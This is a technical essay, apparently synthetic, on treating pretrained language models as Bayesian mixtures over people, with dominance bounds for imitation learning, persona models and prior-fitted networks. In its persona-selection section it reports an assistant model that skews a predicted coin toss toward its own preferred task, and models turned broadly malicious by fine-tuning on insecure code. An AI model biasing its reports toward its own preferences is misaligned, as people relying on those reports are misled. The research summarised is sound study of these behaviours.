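# A pretrained language model as a prior over people: estimating one person's weight and using it to bound imitation from demonstrations

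## Mixtures, prior weights and the bound they give

In imitation learning, a program learns to act, speak or write as a particular person does from a record of what that person did. The designer of a Bayesian imitator starts with a set of candidate people, gives each a weight, and uses Bayes' rule to update the weights as demonstrations come in. The total difference between the imitator's predictions and the person's real behaviour has a provable limit, which depends only on the weight that person had before the first demonstration.

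That number is hard to obtain. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed a cautious Bayesian imitator and noted that its programmers would have to estimate the demonstrator's weight, but they could offer no general guidance on how to do so. A pretrained language model, a network trained to predict the next token of a large body of text, may offer a way to avoid this difficulty. On one account, which *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) calls the latent posterior model, such a network already works like a weighted mixture of many sources. If so, a living person may already have a weight in it, and demonstrations placed in the model's input would update that weight. We could then ask how large the initial weight is and how useful a guarantee based on it would be.

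### Scoring a predictor

A sequence predictor takes the symbols seen so far and returns a probability for each possible next symbol. The symbols may be words, tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) or physical actions. Multiplying the probabilities step by step gives the probability of a whole sequence x = x₁x₂…xₙ, so a predictor and a probability distribution over sequences are the same object. The demonstrator is also such a distribution, μ, where μ(x) is the probability that this person produces exactly x over n steps. The distribution μ need not be simple or stable, since what the person does next may depend on the entire past, and the person may change over time.

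Most of what people say is a reply to something. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, point out that every distribution in the theory can be conditioned on outside information. If we condition on the questions put to the demonstrator, the predictor has to predict only the answers, and the classical bound stays the same.

The log loss of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that occurred. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A probability of one half gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which equals one bit, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6 nats. Because probabilities multiply along a sequence, log losses add, and the total loss of a predictor ρ on x is −ln ρ(x).

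Even a predictor that knew μ exactly would have some log loss, since people are not fully predictable. What measures the quality of ρ is the excess over that unavoidable part, ln μ(x) − ln ρ(x). The average of this excess over the sequences that the demonstrator would produce is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(μ‖ρ) = E_μ [ ln μ(x) − ln ρ(x) ]

The expected excess is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions agree. The excess on a single sequence is negative when ρ gives that sequence a higher probability than μ does.

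### The mixture and the derivation

Suppose now that μ is unknown but that the designer has a list of candidates ν₁, ν₂, and so on, finite or countably infinite. In the setting of imitation each candidate is a persona, a distribution over what some real or fictional source would write. Each persona has a prior weight wₖ greater than zero, and the weights sum to one. The Bayesian mixture is the weighted average

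ξ(x) = Σₖ wₖ νₖ(x)

The mixture ξ averages the personas' probabilities for whole sequences. Drawing from ξ therefore means choosing one persona at random, with probability equal to its prior weight, and letting that persona write the entire sequence. Early symbols carry information about later ones because they are evidence about which persona is writing.

Let the demonstrator be one of the personas, with weight w. Every term of the sum is non-negative, so deleting all of them except the demonstrator's can only make the total smaller:

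ξ(x) ≥ w μ(x), for every sequence x

This property is dominance. Dividing both sides by w ξ(x) and taking logarithms gives, for any sequence that the demonstrator could produce,

ln μ(x) − ln ξ(x) ≤ ln(1/w)

The left side is the excess log loss of the mixture on x. So far no averaging has taken place: the inequality holds on the luckiest and the unluckiest sequence alike. Averaging over the demonstrator's sequences gives D(μ‖ξ) ≤ ln(1/w). By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence over n steps splits into a sum of one-step divergences. With dₜ for the KL divergence between the demonstrator's and the mixture's distributions over the symbol at step t, given the history up to then,

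E_μ [ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ ] ≤ ln(1/w)

The sum can only grow as n increases, but it never exceeds ln(1/w), which does not depend on n. This limit is called the dominance bound.

Ray Solomonoff proved this result in 1978 for sequences of zeros and ones. Marcus Hutter extended it to any finite alphabet in 2001 in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, and the standard statement is the convergence theorem in his *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*. Solomonoff's mixture contains all computable distributions, each with a weight of roughly 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. In that mixture ln(1/w) is about 0.69 K, so the bound on total prediction error is proportional to the length of the source's shortest program. The derivation doesn't depend on programs, so it holds for any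 mixture that gives the demonstrator a nonzero weight, wherever the weights come from.

The inequality for single sequences also gives an upper bound on a component's prior weight. If a mixture's excess loss against a component is ten bits, that component's prior weight is at most 2⁻¹⁰. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) applies this bound to language models that continue the output of small hidden programs. On 86.7% of 23,998 recorded runs, the models lost more than ten bits on the true output. Any deterministic mixture that made the same predictions would have to give the true program a prior weight below about one in a thousand. Because the sequences ended by the ninth position, the test can show that a weight is small but not that it is zero.

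### One weight in numbers

For a demonstrator with a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, the bound for the entire future is 20 × ln 2, or 13.9 nats.

Pinsker's inequality converts the limit in nats into a limit on the number of steps at which the mixture differs substantially from the demonstrator. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of next symbols. Pinsker's inequality states that the KL divergence is at least twice the square of this distance. A step at which the mixture differs from the demonstrator by 0.1 or more in total variation therefore adds at least 0.02 nats to the sum. Since the expected sum is at most 13.86 nats, the expected number of such steps is at most 13.86 / 0.02, or about 693, however long the conversation is.

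The same arithmetic for other weights shows how gently the limit rises as the weight falls:

| Prior weight | Bound (nats) | Expected steps off by 0.1 or more | Expected steps off by 0.01 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 35 | 3,466 |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 13.9 | 693 | 69,315 |
| 1 in 8 billion | 22.8 | 1,140 | 114,000 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 69.3 | 3,466 | 346,574 |

The third row is the weight each person would get if the prior were spread evenly over eight billion people. The bound depends only on the logarithm of the weight, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand changes the bound by 6.9 nats. The required precision matters far more, because making the required agreement ten times finer allows a hundred times as many exceptions.

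For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, the counts are much smaller. Each step at which the mixture gives the demonstrator's actual choice a probability of one half or less has a log loss of at least ln 2, so a total of 13.86 nats allows at most twenty such steps. Intuitively, each of these steps removes at least half of the remaining weight from the mixture.

*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives a bound for an imitator that must commit to one guess at each step. For any loss between 0 and 1 per step, the square root of the mixture's total expected loss is at most √(2 ln(1/w)) larger than the same quantity for a predictor that knows μ. Here that difference is at most 5.3. If a predictor with perfect knowledge of the person would still make 10,000 wrong guesses on average, the mixture would make at most about 11,100 on average.

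All these figures are expectations, so a single run may do worse. Markov's inequality gives a loose limit of 69,300 steps off by 0.1 or more, with 99% probability. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) cites an earlier theorem that gives a tighter one. The theorem bounds the sum over all time of the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of difference between distributions, which is never smaller than the square of the total variation. With probability at least 1 − δ, this sum is at most ln(1/w) + 2 ln(1/δ). For δ = 0.01 the theorem's bound is 23.1, and dividing that by 0.1² gives at most about 2,300 steps. For the KL sum itself, the paper proves a looser limit, 333 nats in the same case, and shows by example that it is close to the best possible.

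None of these results determines when the errors happen. Suppose the mixture contains a second persona, with far more weight than the demonstrator, who writes exactly as the demonstrator does except when someone asks for help with a crime. Until such a request arrives, the demonstrations fit both personas equally well, so their relative weights don't change. The mixture can therefore make a thousand near-perfect predictions and then a serious error on the next one without violating the bound.

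### The bound from a later moment

In practice the imitator takes over after some demonstrations, and the errors that matter are the ones still to come. Let h be the history so far. By Bayes' rule the demonstrator's posterior weight is

w(h) = w μ(h) / ξ(h)

A persona gains weight when it gave the observed symbols a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight when it gave them a lower one. The mixture's next prediction, the posterior predictive, is the average of the personas' predictions under their posterior weights. From h onward, ξ is therefore still a Bayesian mixture of the same personas, each conditioned on h and weighted by its posterior weight. The same derivation applies, so the expected excess log loss over everything after h is at most ln(1/w(h)), as Chernov and colleagues note for general mixtures.

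If demonstrations raise the weight in the example from 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻⁵, the remaining bound is 3.5 nats, which means that the expected number of further steps with predictions off by 0.1 or more is at most 173. Each doubling of the posterior weight lowers this limit by about 35 steps.

Rearranging the definition of the posterior weight gives an exact account of where the rest went. The excess log loss on h is ln μ(h) − ln ξ(h), and by the formula above this equals ln w(h) − ln w. Hence, on every history,

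excess loss so far + ln(1/w(h)) = ln(1/w)

By algebra, the past excess loss and the remaining bound always add up to the original 13.9 nats. The imitator learns who the demonstrator is only by predicting them badly. Once it has lost all 13.9 nats, its posterior weight on the demonstrator is one and it has nothing left to learn about who they are.

The identity also shows how the remaining bound can grow. Suppose a mixture gives equal weight to two personas, one who answers yes or no by tossing a fair coin and one who always answers yes. If the demonstrator is the coin-tosser, the starting bound is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the first ten answers all happen to be yes, the coin-tosser's posterior weight falls to 1 in 1,025, and the bound on future excess loss rises to 6.9 nats. The mixture predicted those ten answers better than the demonstrator's own distribution did, because it gave more and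 more weight to the persona who always says yes, but it will incur a large loss when the demonstrator first answers no. Chernov and colleagues warn that Solomonoff's predictor can likewise predict the future very badly after a past that is untypical of its source.

Such pasts are rare when the demonstrator really produces them. Ten heads in a row have a chance of 1 in 1,024, and a step in the proof by Lattimore and colleagues shows more generally that the probability that the remaining bound ever rises c nats or more above its starting value is at most e⁻ᶜ. For a rise of 4.6 nats, that is at most about one in a hundred. The e⁻ᶜ limit doesn't apply if somebody picks the demonstrations, for example by selecting a writer's ten most cheerful letters. The bound with w(h) still holds for what the writer does next given those letters, but w(h) may be far smaller than it would be after an ordinary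 sample of the same length.

### What the bound assumes

The first line of the derivation keeps the demonstrator's term and drops the others, so the mixture must include the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues explicitly assume this condition, called realisability, but concede that it is infeasible in many real settings, since a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. Hutter shows that a near match can be enough. If the mixture contains a persona with weight w whose KL divergence from the demonstrator never exceeds c, the bound becomes ln(1/w) + c. But c has to cover the whole sequence. A persona that is off by only 0.01 nats per step adds ten nats over a thousand steps, and after about 1,400 steps the mismatch adds more to the bound than the weight of 2⁻²⁰ does.

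If people differ by degrees, the personas form a continuum. No single persona then has a positive weight, so dominance in its simple form no longer holds. For smooth families with d adjustable parameters, Hutter gives a replacement bound with an added term of (d/2) ln(n/2π), which grows slowly but without limit as the number of steps n increases. With ten parameters, this term is 37 nats after 10,000 steps and 60 after a million.

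The expectation in the bound is over sequences that the demonstrator produces. At each step, the predictor predicts the next symbol from what the person actually did up to then. A program that writes in the person's place works from a history that includes its own earlier output, and the derivation gives no bound for such histories.

The predictor must also be exactly ξ, with every persona's weight updated by Bayes' rule at every step. A language model is only trained to reduce log loss on text, without an explicit list of personas and weights. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) describes the ideal case that links such a model to ξ. If each training sequence comes from a source drawn at random according to some prior, then a sufficiently expressive model that reaches the lowest possible expected log loss makes the same predictions as the mixture under that prior. Li and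 Teng note that the classical theory covers only this exact minimiser, which practical training generally does not reach.

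## The view that a pretrained model is already a mixture over authors and characters

Li and Teng's ideal case requires each training text to come from a source drawn at random. Ordinary text roughly fits this description, because every document has one or more authors whose subject, habits and opinions tend to persist throughout. A network should therefore predict the next token better if it infers the kind of document and who wrote it. On this view, pretraining yields a mixture over sources without anyone having listed them.

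### A hidden concept behind each document

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a theorem in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They wanted to explain in-context learning, in which a model's predictions improve from examples in its input while its parameters stay the same. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", although nobody had explicitly trained it to learn from lists of examples.

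In their account, a document is generated in two stages. First, a concept θ is drawn at random from a prior p(θ). A concept is roughly a kind of document, such as the short Wikipedia biography, which usually moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Then a hidden Markov model generates the text by moving randomly among a fixed set of unobserved states and emitting one token at each. The concept sets the probabilities of moving between states.

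A predictor sees only the tokens, so the best it can do is to average over the concepts that might have produced them:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

This is the posterior predictive, with concepts in place of personas. If the examples in a prompt move nearly all the posterior weight to one concept, the average reduces to that concept's predictions. The model then appears to have learned a new task, although it has only identified one already in its prior.

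The difficulty is that a list of examples is a very odd document. After "German", a biography would go on to an occupation, but the list jumps to "Mahatma Gandhi". Such jumps are improbable even under the concept that produced the examples, so they can count as evidence against it. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the usual tool for showing that a posterior settles on the right answer, typically assumes that the observations are independent or come from the model itself, and these prompts meet neither condition.

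### What the theorem concludes

In the formal set-up, a prompt contains n examples of k tokens each, with a delimiter such as a line break between them. The last token of each example is the answer. All the examples come from one concept θ*, but each begins afresh from a randomly chosen state. For any other concept θ, let KLⱼ be the expected KL divergence between the prompt's distribution over the j-th token of an example and the distribution that θ gives, with the earlier tokens of the example known. The concept θ* is distinguishable if, for every other θ,

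KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side is the evidence against θ in a single example. The right side is an upper bound on how much the unnatural starts and delimiters can distort the predictions. Only the left side grows with k, so longer examples make the condition easier to meet.

To illustrate the condition, suppose a wrong concept loses 0.5 nats per token, or 5 nats over a ten-token example, and the two error terms add up to 3 nats. Each example then moves the log odds towards the right concept by at least 2 nats on average. If the right concept starts with a weight of 2⁻²⁰ and the wrong one with nearly all the rest, the log odds start at 13.9 nats in favour of the wrong concept, and it takes about seven examples to bring them to zero.

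The theorem shows that if θ* is distinguishable, then as the number of examples goes to infinity, the model's most probable answer becomes the most probable answer under the prompt's own distribution, and its error rate falls to the lowest possible value. When concepts form a continuum, the nearest neighbours of θ* always violate this condition, but they make nearly the same predictions as θ*. Xie and colleagues prove that the remaining excess error then falls roughly in proportion to 1/k.

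The dominance bound covers the whole predicted distribution at every length, but this theorem covers only the top answer in the limit. Both need realisability. Xie and colleagues assume that θ* belongs to the family of concepts, and also that the network fits the pretraining distribution exactly. Their theorem does allow for histories that look unlike any training document. An imitator needs this because fifty answers by one person, pasted one after another into a model's input, form such a history.

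### The GINC experiments

To see whether real networks behave this way, Xie and colleagues generated a small artificial dataset called GINC. It contains 1,000 documents, with about 10 million tokens in total, drawn from five concepts. Each concept is a hidden Markov model, and all five have equal prior weights. They trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time. Each prompt contained 0 to 64 examples of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens, and there were 2,500 prompts for each setting. The correct answer was always the most probable token, so a perfect predictor would score 100%.

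Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length, for both kinds of network. With 64 examples of ten tokens, the scores were as follows:

| Network | 50-token vocabulary | 100-token vocabulary | 150-token vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 60.2% | 67.4% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 84.7% | 88.7% | 98.1% |
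| LSTM | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.2% |

Three further runs tested the explanation. When the training data contained only one concept, extra examples in the prompt did not help. In-context learning also failed when the data contained every possible transition between tokens but in random order. These two results support the claim that in-context learning comes from a mixture in the training data. In the third run, the prompts came from five concepts absent from the training data, and the network again failed to learn from the examples. A model would likewise fail to learn from a demonstrator who resembled no source in its training data.

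Other results fit the theory less well. With the 50-token vocabulary, the 12-layer and 16-layer transformers and the LSTM predicted held-out documents about equally well, with losses of 1.33, 1.33 and 1.35. But the LSTM scored 11 to 15 points higher on the prompts, well outside the 95% intervals. Prompts are so improbable under the training distribution that a network's average loss on documents is a poor predictor of its performance on them. The theorem avoids this problem only by assuming that the model fits the training distribution exactly.

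Accuracy also depended on the order of the examples. Xie and colleagues tried all 24 orders of ten sets of four examples, and accuracy differed by 10 to 40% between orders of the same set. In a variant with twelve concepts and more predictable transitions, a few examples gave lower accuracy than none, and accuracy recovered only with more examples. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar format initially interferes with the network's predictions, and they note that GPT-3 shows the same dip on some language tasks. All of these experiments measured accuracy, which is a weaker test than checking whether the network's probabilities follow Bayes' rule.

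### From concepts to characters

Nothing in the mathematics requires a concept to be a task. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the distribution P of a model without a prompt as

P = Σᵢ wᵢ Pᵢ

where each component Pᵢ might be the language of one source of training data. The weights wᵢ belong to the model before it receives any input, and a prompt then reweights the components. This has the same form as the Bayesian mixture ξ, and it would give each source a prior weight.

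The equation alone, however, places no restriction on a model, because any distribution can be split into components in many ways. Suppose a model predicts two yes-or-no answers and gives each of the four possible pairs a probability of one quarter. This distribution could describe one person who tosses a fair coin for each answer, an even mixture of four people who each always give a different pair, or an even mixture of two people who toss a fair coin for the first answer, which one then repeats and the other reverses. The person who tosses a coin for each answer has a weight of one in the first case and is absent from the other two, yet all three give identical predictions. Showing that people are components of a language model therefore requires more evidence than the fact that its distribution can be written as a sum over people.

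Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, treated the components as personas and used the formula to choose three examples, to try to move as much posterior weight as possible to a given persona φ. By Bayes' rule, an example x multiplies the weight of φ by p(x | φ) / p(x), the same ratio that governs a demonstrator's posterior weight. They took p(x) from the original model and p(x | φ) from a copy fine-tuned on statements typical of the persona. The fine-tuning took less than a minute on one processor.

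They tested the method on 99 personas, each with 500 statements the persona would endorse and 500 it would reject. The model had to answer yes or no to each statement as the persona would. Llama-2, a chat model from Meta, gave the right answer 65.5% of the time without examples, 79.7% with three random examples, and 88.1% with examples chosen by the ratio. On GPT-J, the only one of their three models without assistant training, choosing examples by the ratio instead of at random raised accuracy from 58.4% to 67.0%.

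The gains show that the Bayesian formula is good at identifying informative examples. They don't measure any persona's prior weight, which is the same for every candidate example and so drops out of the comparison. The fine-tuned copy is also a separate network, and its distribution is not guaranteed to be a component of the original. Finally, these personas are traits such as agreeableness or narcissism, which millions of people share.

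Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, use a hidden variable z that is closer to an individual. It is a speaker in a particular state, with emotions, beliefs and goals. They write the distribution of human replies in a given context as an integral over z. As in Li and Teng's ideal case, a model trained to convergence on representative data would approach the predictions of this human mixture. They therefore call pretrained models "Persona Mixture Models". They also report that short samples of one person's dialogue can bind such a model to a persona.

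Their test compared seven open-weight base models with their assistant versions on dialogue from five collections. The base models had nearly the same loss on human replies as on their own. The assistant versions had a very low loss on their own replies and a much higher loss on human replies. This is good evidence that assistant training moves a model away from human dialogue, and a reason to prefer base models as priors over people.

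Equal average loss on human text and on a model's own samples is weaker evidence for a mixture over speakers. A model that captured only how often each word occurs would also show this, because its samples would have the same word frequencies as human text. Kang and colleagues also find that base models may lose track of a speaker's intentions over long contexts. An exact mixture would not, since its posterior weights reflect the entire history.

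### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, gathered the widest range of evidence that language models represent characters. They wrote it for Anthropic, which develops the Claude assistants, and credit the idea to several earlier authors. They argue that predicting the next line of a Barack Obama speech requires a model of Obama, and that predicting a forum thread requires models of the people in it. A pretrained network is therefore something like an author who has to understand many characters.

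The formal statement of *the persona selection model* is Bayesian. Pretraining teaches the network a distribution over personas, which includes various hypotheses about a character called the Assistant. Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a chat assistant, updates that distribution. Each training episode serves as evidence, shifting weight toward hypotheses under which the Assistant would have given the desired response. The result is still a distribution, so the context of a conversation can shift it again.

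Some of the evidence comes from how models generalise from narrow training. Marks and colleagues describe a model that, after training to use archaic names for birds, answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century and said the United States had 38 states. People who use such names mostly lived then, so the training examples should favour a persona from that time. Researchers trained another model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German", without any examples of Pangolin's answers. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. If the persona account is right, what others write about a person can shape that person's component, as the person's own writing can.

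Models' behaviour is a second kind of evidence. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Marks and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network builds the Assistant from human sources.

Evidence from inside the networks bears more directly on pretraining. Researchers found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o that strongly controls whether the model behaves badly after a certain kind of fine-tuning. The same feature is active on pretraining text that quotes morally questionable characters. Others found a direction in several models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from less assistant-like characters. This direction already exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful human types. A third group found directions for traits such as sycophancy that training data, instructions and in-context examples can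 all strengthen or weaken. Since training and prompting can affect the same directions, it is more plausible that both act as updates on one distribution.

Marks and colleagues consider the view that fine-tuning is Bayesian conditioning somewhat too strong for the evidence. Current methods may also find features that a network carries over from pretraining more easily than those it learns later, which would make the persona account look better supported than it is. Some errors are also unlike those a person would make. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no, then yes, and apologised for the confusion. Marks and colleagues suggest that this was a failed attempt by the network to portray a consistent character, but that explanation makes the persona account harder to refute.

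One of their experiments matters for anyone choosing a network to use as a prior. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to toss a coin to decide between a task that Claude likes and one that it dislikes, and had it continue the user's words. In one example, it gave an 88% probability to the side that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. The base version typically gave about 50% to each. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected the network's prediction of the result the user would report.

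Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the post, lists as open questions whether post-training also gives a network goals that belong to no persona, and whether the account will still hold as post-training grows. Neither question applies to a base model, which has had no post-training. But none of the evidence in the post measures the weight of an individual person. Most of it concerns assistants, and the part that concerns base models is about traits and types of character.

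Without measured weights, the persona account also explains more results afterwards than it predicts in advance. One of its main examples is a model that became broadly malicious after training on insecure code. Malicious programmers write insecure code, but careless ones are far more common, so a Bayesian update with realistic weights might have favoured carelessness. A defender can reply that the vulnerabilities in the training examples appeared for no apparent reason, which suggests malice. The account could have explained either result, and ruling one out beforehand would have required numbers for the prior and the likelihoods.

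### What counts as a persona

These works don't share a definition. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) remark that the meaning of "persona" "stays vague". They define a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has a single persona, because the persona and the situation together predict the behaviour. Kang and colleagues' z, by contrast, includes passing states, so the same person would have one value of z in a good mood and another in a bad mood.

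*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) defines a persona as a consistent set of tendencies, such as agreeing with the user, and scores each response from 0 to 1 by how strongly it expresses the persona. Two people can have the same score for agreeableness and write entirely different letters. The score assigns no probability to a letter, so it cannot serve as a component's likelihood in Bayes' rule. Warncke, Riché and Tan (2026), in *Concrete Research Ideas on AI Personas*, still list the basic science of personas as a topic for future projects.

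A dominance bound for one person needs a persona in the stricter sense of a full probability distribution μ. A trait or a short description is a property that many such distributions share. As Kang and colleagues point out, a few demographic facts leave an individual massively underspecified. Two runs from the same description can therefore produce two different people without either result being an error. The weight of "a retired teacher from Ohio" in a mixture would be the sum of the weights of everyone who fits, which may be tens of thousands of times the weight of a typical person in that group.

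Minder and colleagues also tested whether a source's weight depends only on its share of the training data. They invented a speaker with a fixed set of values and inserted the speaker's comments, about 53 tokens each, into roughly 10% of a network's pretraining documents. One network with three billion parameters was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only in the final stage. Both networks learned to predict exactly the same set of tokens and then had identical post-training. But the first followed the invented speaker's values more closely, and it ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the second ranked learning and creativity highest.

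The ideal learner that Li and Teng describe would make the same predictions whatever the order of its training data. Real networks apparently do not, so counting a source's words in the corpus is not enough to determine its weight. The comparison is somewhat limited because Minder and colleagues tested finished assistants, not base models, and because the second network received the annotated documents a second time, as context for the comments.

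### How far the argument reaches

GINC is very different from the data used to train a model of the web. Each GINC concept averaged about 200 documents and 2 million tokens, far more text than most people ever publish. The networks had to learn only five concepts, each a hidden Markov model. The theorem allows many more concepts, but it assumes that each is a hidden Markov model and that the network has learned the whole mixture exactly.

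Defenders of the mixture view have a good reply to part of this. Authors produced the text, so drawing a document at random from a corpus also draws its author. The corpus is therefore a mixture over authors, even if it can also be split in other ways. Any network that predicts the corpus well must approximate that mixture's predictions.

However, the approximation may be too coarse to single out individuals, according to a rough calculation that none of these works makes. Suppose eight million people belong to a type that has a thousandth of the total weight, so that each person has a weight of 1 in 8 billion. Suppose also that one person's own distribution predicts their writing better than the type does by 0.01 nats per token. The type starts with eight million times the person's weight, a lead of 15.9 nats, so the person's component needs about 1,600 tokens to catch up. In shorter documents,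 a network that has learned only the type will predict almost as well as one that has learned the person, so these documents provide little training signal for learning the person. A name at the top of the page can close most of the gap at once, but only for people whose names occur often enough in the training data.

Another reply is that the network need not contain separate personas. *R²A* (2026) splits a model's behaviour into selecting a persona and realising it, but describes this split as functional, so the two steps do not have to match separate parts of the network. The dominance bound doesn't depend on what is inside the predictor either, because its derivation uses only the dominance inequality. In the example of the two yes-or-no answers, the coin-tosser is missing from two of the three lists, yet the inequality holds with w = 1 for all three. Whether a language model has a useful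 bound for a particular person therefore depends on the probabilities it gives to what that person might write, and one can examine those without first deciding what a persona is.

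## The view that the prior should be chosen and trained in: prior-fitted networks

If a pretrained language model contains a mixture over people, nobody chose the mixture's weights, so anyone who needs one person's weight has to estimate it after training. The alternative is to choose the prior first and train a network to make the predictions that follow from it. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) proposed such networks in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* as a fast statistical tool for small datasets, and called them prior-data fitted networks, or prior-fitted networks for short.

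The method needs only a sampler, a program that draws artificial datasets from the prior. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), an older standard method, explores the posterior by a long random walk and requires a formula for the posterior, at least up to a constant factor. For many priors it is easy to write a sampler but hard to compute such a formula.

### The training loop

Training repeats the same few steps, often millions of times:

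1. Draw a task from the prior. A task is a rule for producing data, such as a curve or, for an imitator, a persona.
2. Let the task produce a dataset of inputs and outputs, for example questions and answers.
3. Hide some of the outputs, and show the network everything else.
4. Compute the log loss of the network's predictions for the hidden outputs, and adjust its parameters slightly to reduce it.
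5. Discard the dataset and start again with a new task.

After training, the network's parameters stay fixed, so it learns about a new dataset only in context. The user puts a real dataset into the network's input, and the network returns its prediction in a single pass.

The network learns the Bayesian answer from frequencies in the training data, without anyone computing a posterior or telling it which task produced a dataset. Suppose the sampler chooses each of the two earlier personas, the coin-tosser and the one who always says yes, half the time. Of the datasets that begin with three yeses, 8 in 9 come from the persona who always says yes, and 17 in 18 continue with a fourth yes. To reach the lowest possible log loss, a network must therefore give yes a probability of 17/18 after three yeses, which is the posterior predictive probability.

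For the general case, let D be the visible part of a dataset, x the input of a hidden example and y its output. The loss of a network q is

loss(q) = E[ −ln q(y | x, D) ]

where the average is over everything the sampler can produce. Now group together all the draws that have the same D and x. Within a group, y follows the posterior predictive p(y | x, D) by definition, so the group's average loss is −Σ p ln q, summed over the possible values of y. Writing −ln q as ln(p/q) − ln p splits the loss into two parts:

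loss(q) = E[ KL(p ‖ q) ] + E[ −ln p(y | x, D) ]

The second part is the posterior predictive's own loss, and it doesn't depend on the network. Training can reduce only the first part, which is zero when q equals p on every dataset the prior can produce. After three yeses in the example, the second part is 0.215 nats, and a network that gave yes a probability of 0.9 would add 0.013 nats to the loss. Müller and colleagues prove that if some setting of the parameters reproduces the posterior predictive, the setting with the lowest loss does too.

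A language model predicts every next token, so its loss is a sum over positions. Aswadi, Ma and Wei show in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) that, by the chain rule, the KL terms at these positions add up to D(ξ‖q), the divergence of the network q from the mixture ξ. This divergence is an average over sequences drawn from the mixture, whereas the dominance bound averages over one demonstrator's sequences. A network can therefore predict a rare person badly with almost no effect on its training loss.

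### What the designer gains

Müller and colleagues first tested the network on Gaussian processes, which are priors over smooth curves for which the posterior predictive has an exact formula. They found the network's means and confidence intervals almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and its loss came closer to the optimum with more training datasets. They then made the smoothness and scale of the curves random, which leaves no exact formula. The network approximated this posterior predictive better than two common methods, and was more than 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other, a form of MCMC.

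Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this approach will come to dominate Bayesian prediction. They see its main attraction as letting designers state their assumptions by writing the sampler. For instance, someone who expects missing values in the real data includes them in the artificial datasets. Their chief example is TabPFN, a network for small tables that trains on random causal models, in which each quantity depends on several others plus noise. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it predicts better after five seconds than its rivals do after four hours of tuning.

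A designer who chooses the prior would know the weights in a dominance bound without having to estimate them. If the sampler picks each of a thousand personas equally often, each has a weight of 1/1,000 and the bound is 6.9 nats. This works only for a list of separate personas. With continuous parameters, like those of the random curves, the designer has to use the weaker bound for smooth families. The known weights are also those of the exact mixture, which a real network only approximates.

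In their position paper, Müller and colleagues describe a failure of approximation. The original design ignores the order of the examples, and transformers of that kind have difficulty counting identical ones. They trained such a network on coin tosses and then showed it various numbers of heads with no tails. The correct prediction depends on the number of heads, and the network could not produce it. Such a network would have the same trouble with the two-persona example. Language models take token positions into account, so they do not necessarily have this problem.

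Aswadi and colleagues credit Ortega and colleagues with establishing the equivalence between training sequence models on random sources and Bayesian prediction. They also cite experiments by Mikulik and colleagues (2020), Genewein and colleagues (2023) and Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024), in which trained sequence models came close to the exact posterior predictive on artificial tasks. Grau-Moya and colleagues chose an especially broad prior by training transformers on the output of random programs, which approximates Solomonoff's mixture.

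Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, later trained transformers to sample from the posterior over the hidden parameters themselves, and the samples were similar in quality to those from MCMC. But *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) found that a transformer matched the Bayesian predictor less closely as the mixture gained components and dimensions, and a mixture over people would have a great many of both.

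### A language model trained on no language

In the position paper, Müller and colleagues also expected that a non-Bayesian treatment would probably always work better for language modelling. *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) has since applied the method to text. Its Prior-Fitted Language Model has about 300 million parameters and predicts bytes, the 256 values computers use to store text. It was trained on 150 billion bytes of artificial sequences that contained no human language.

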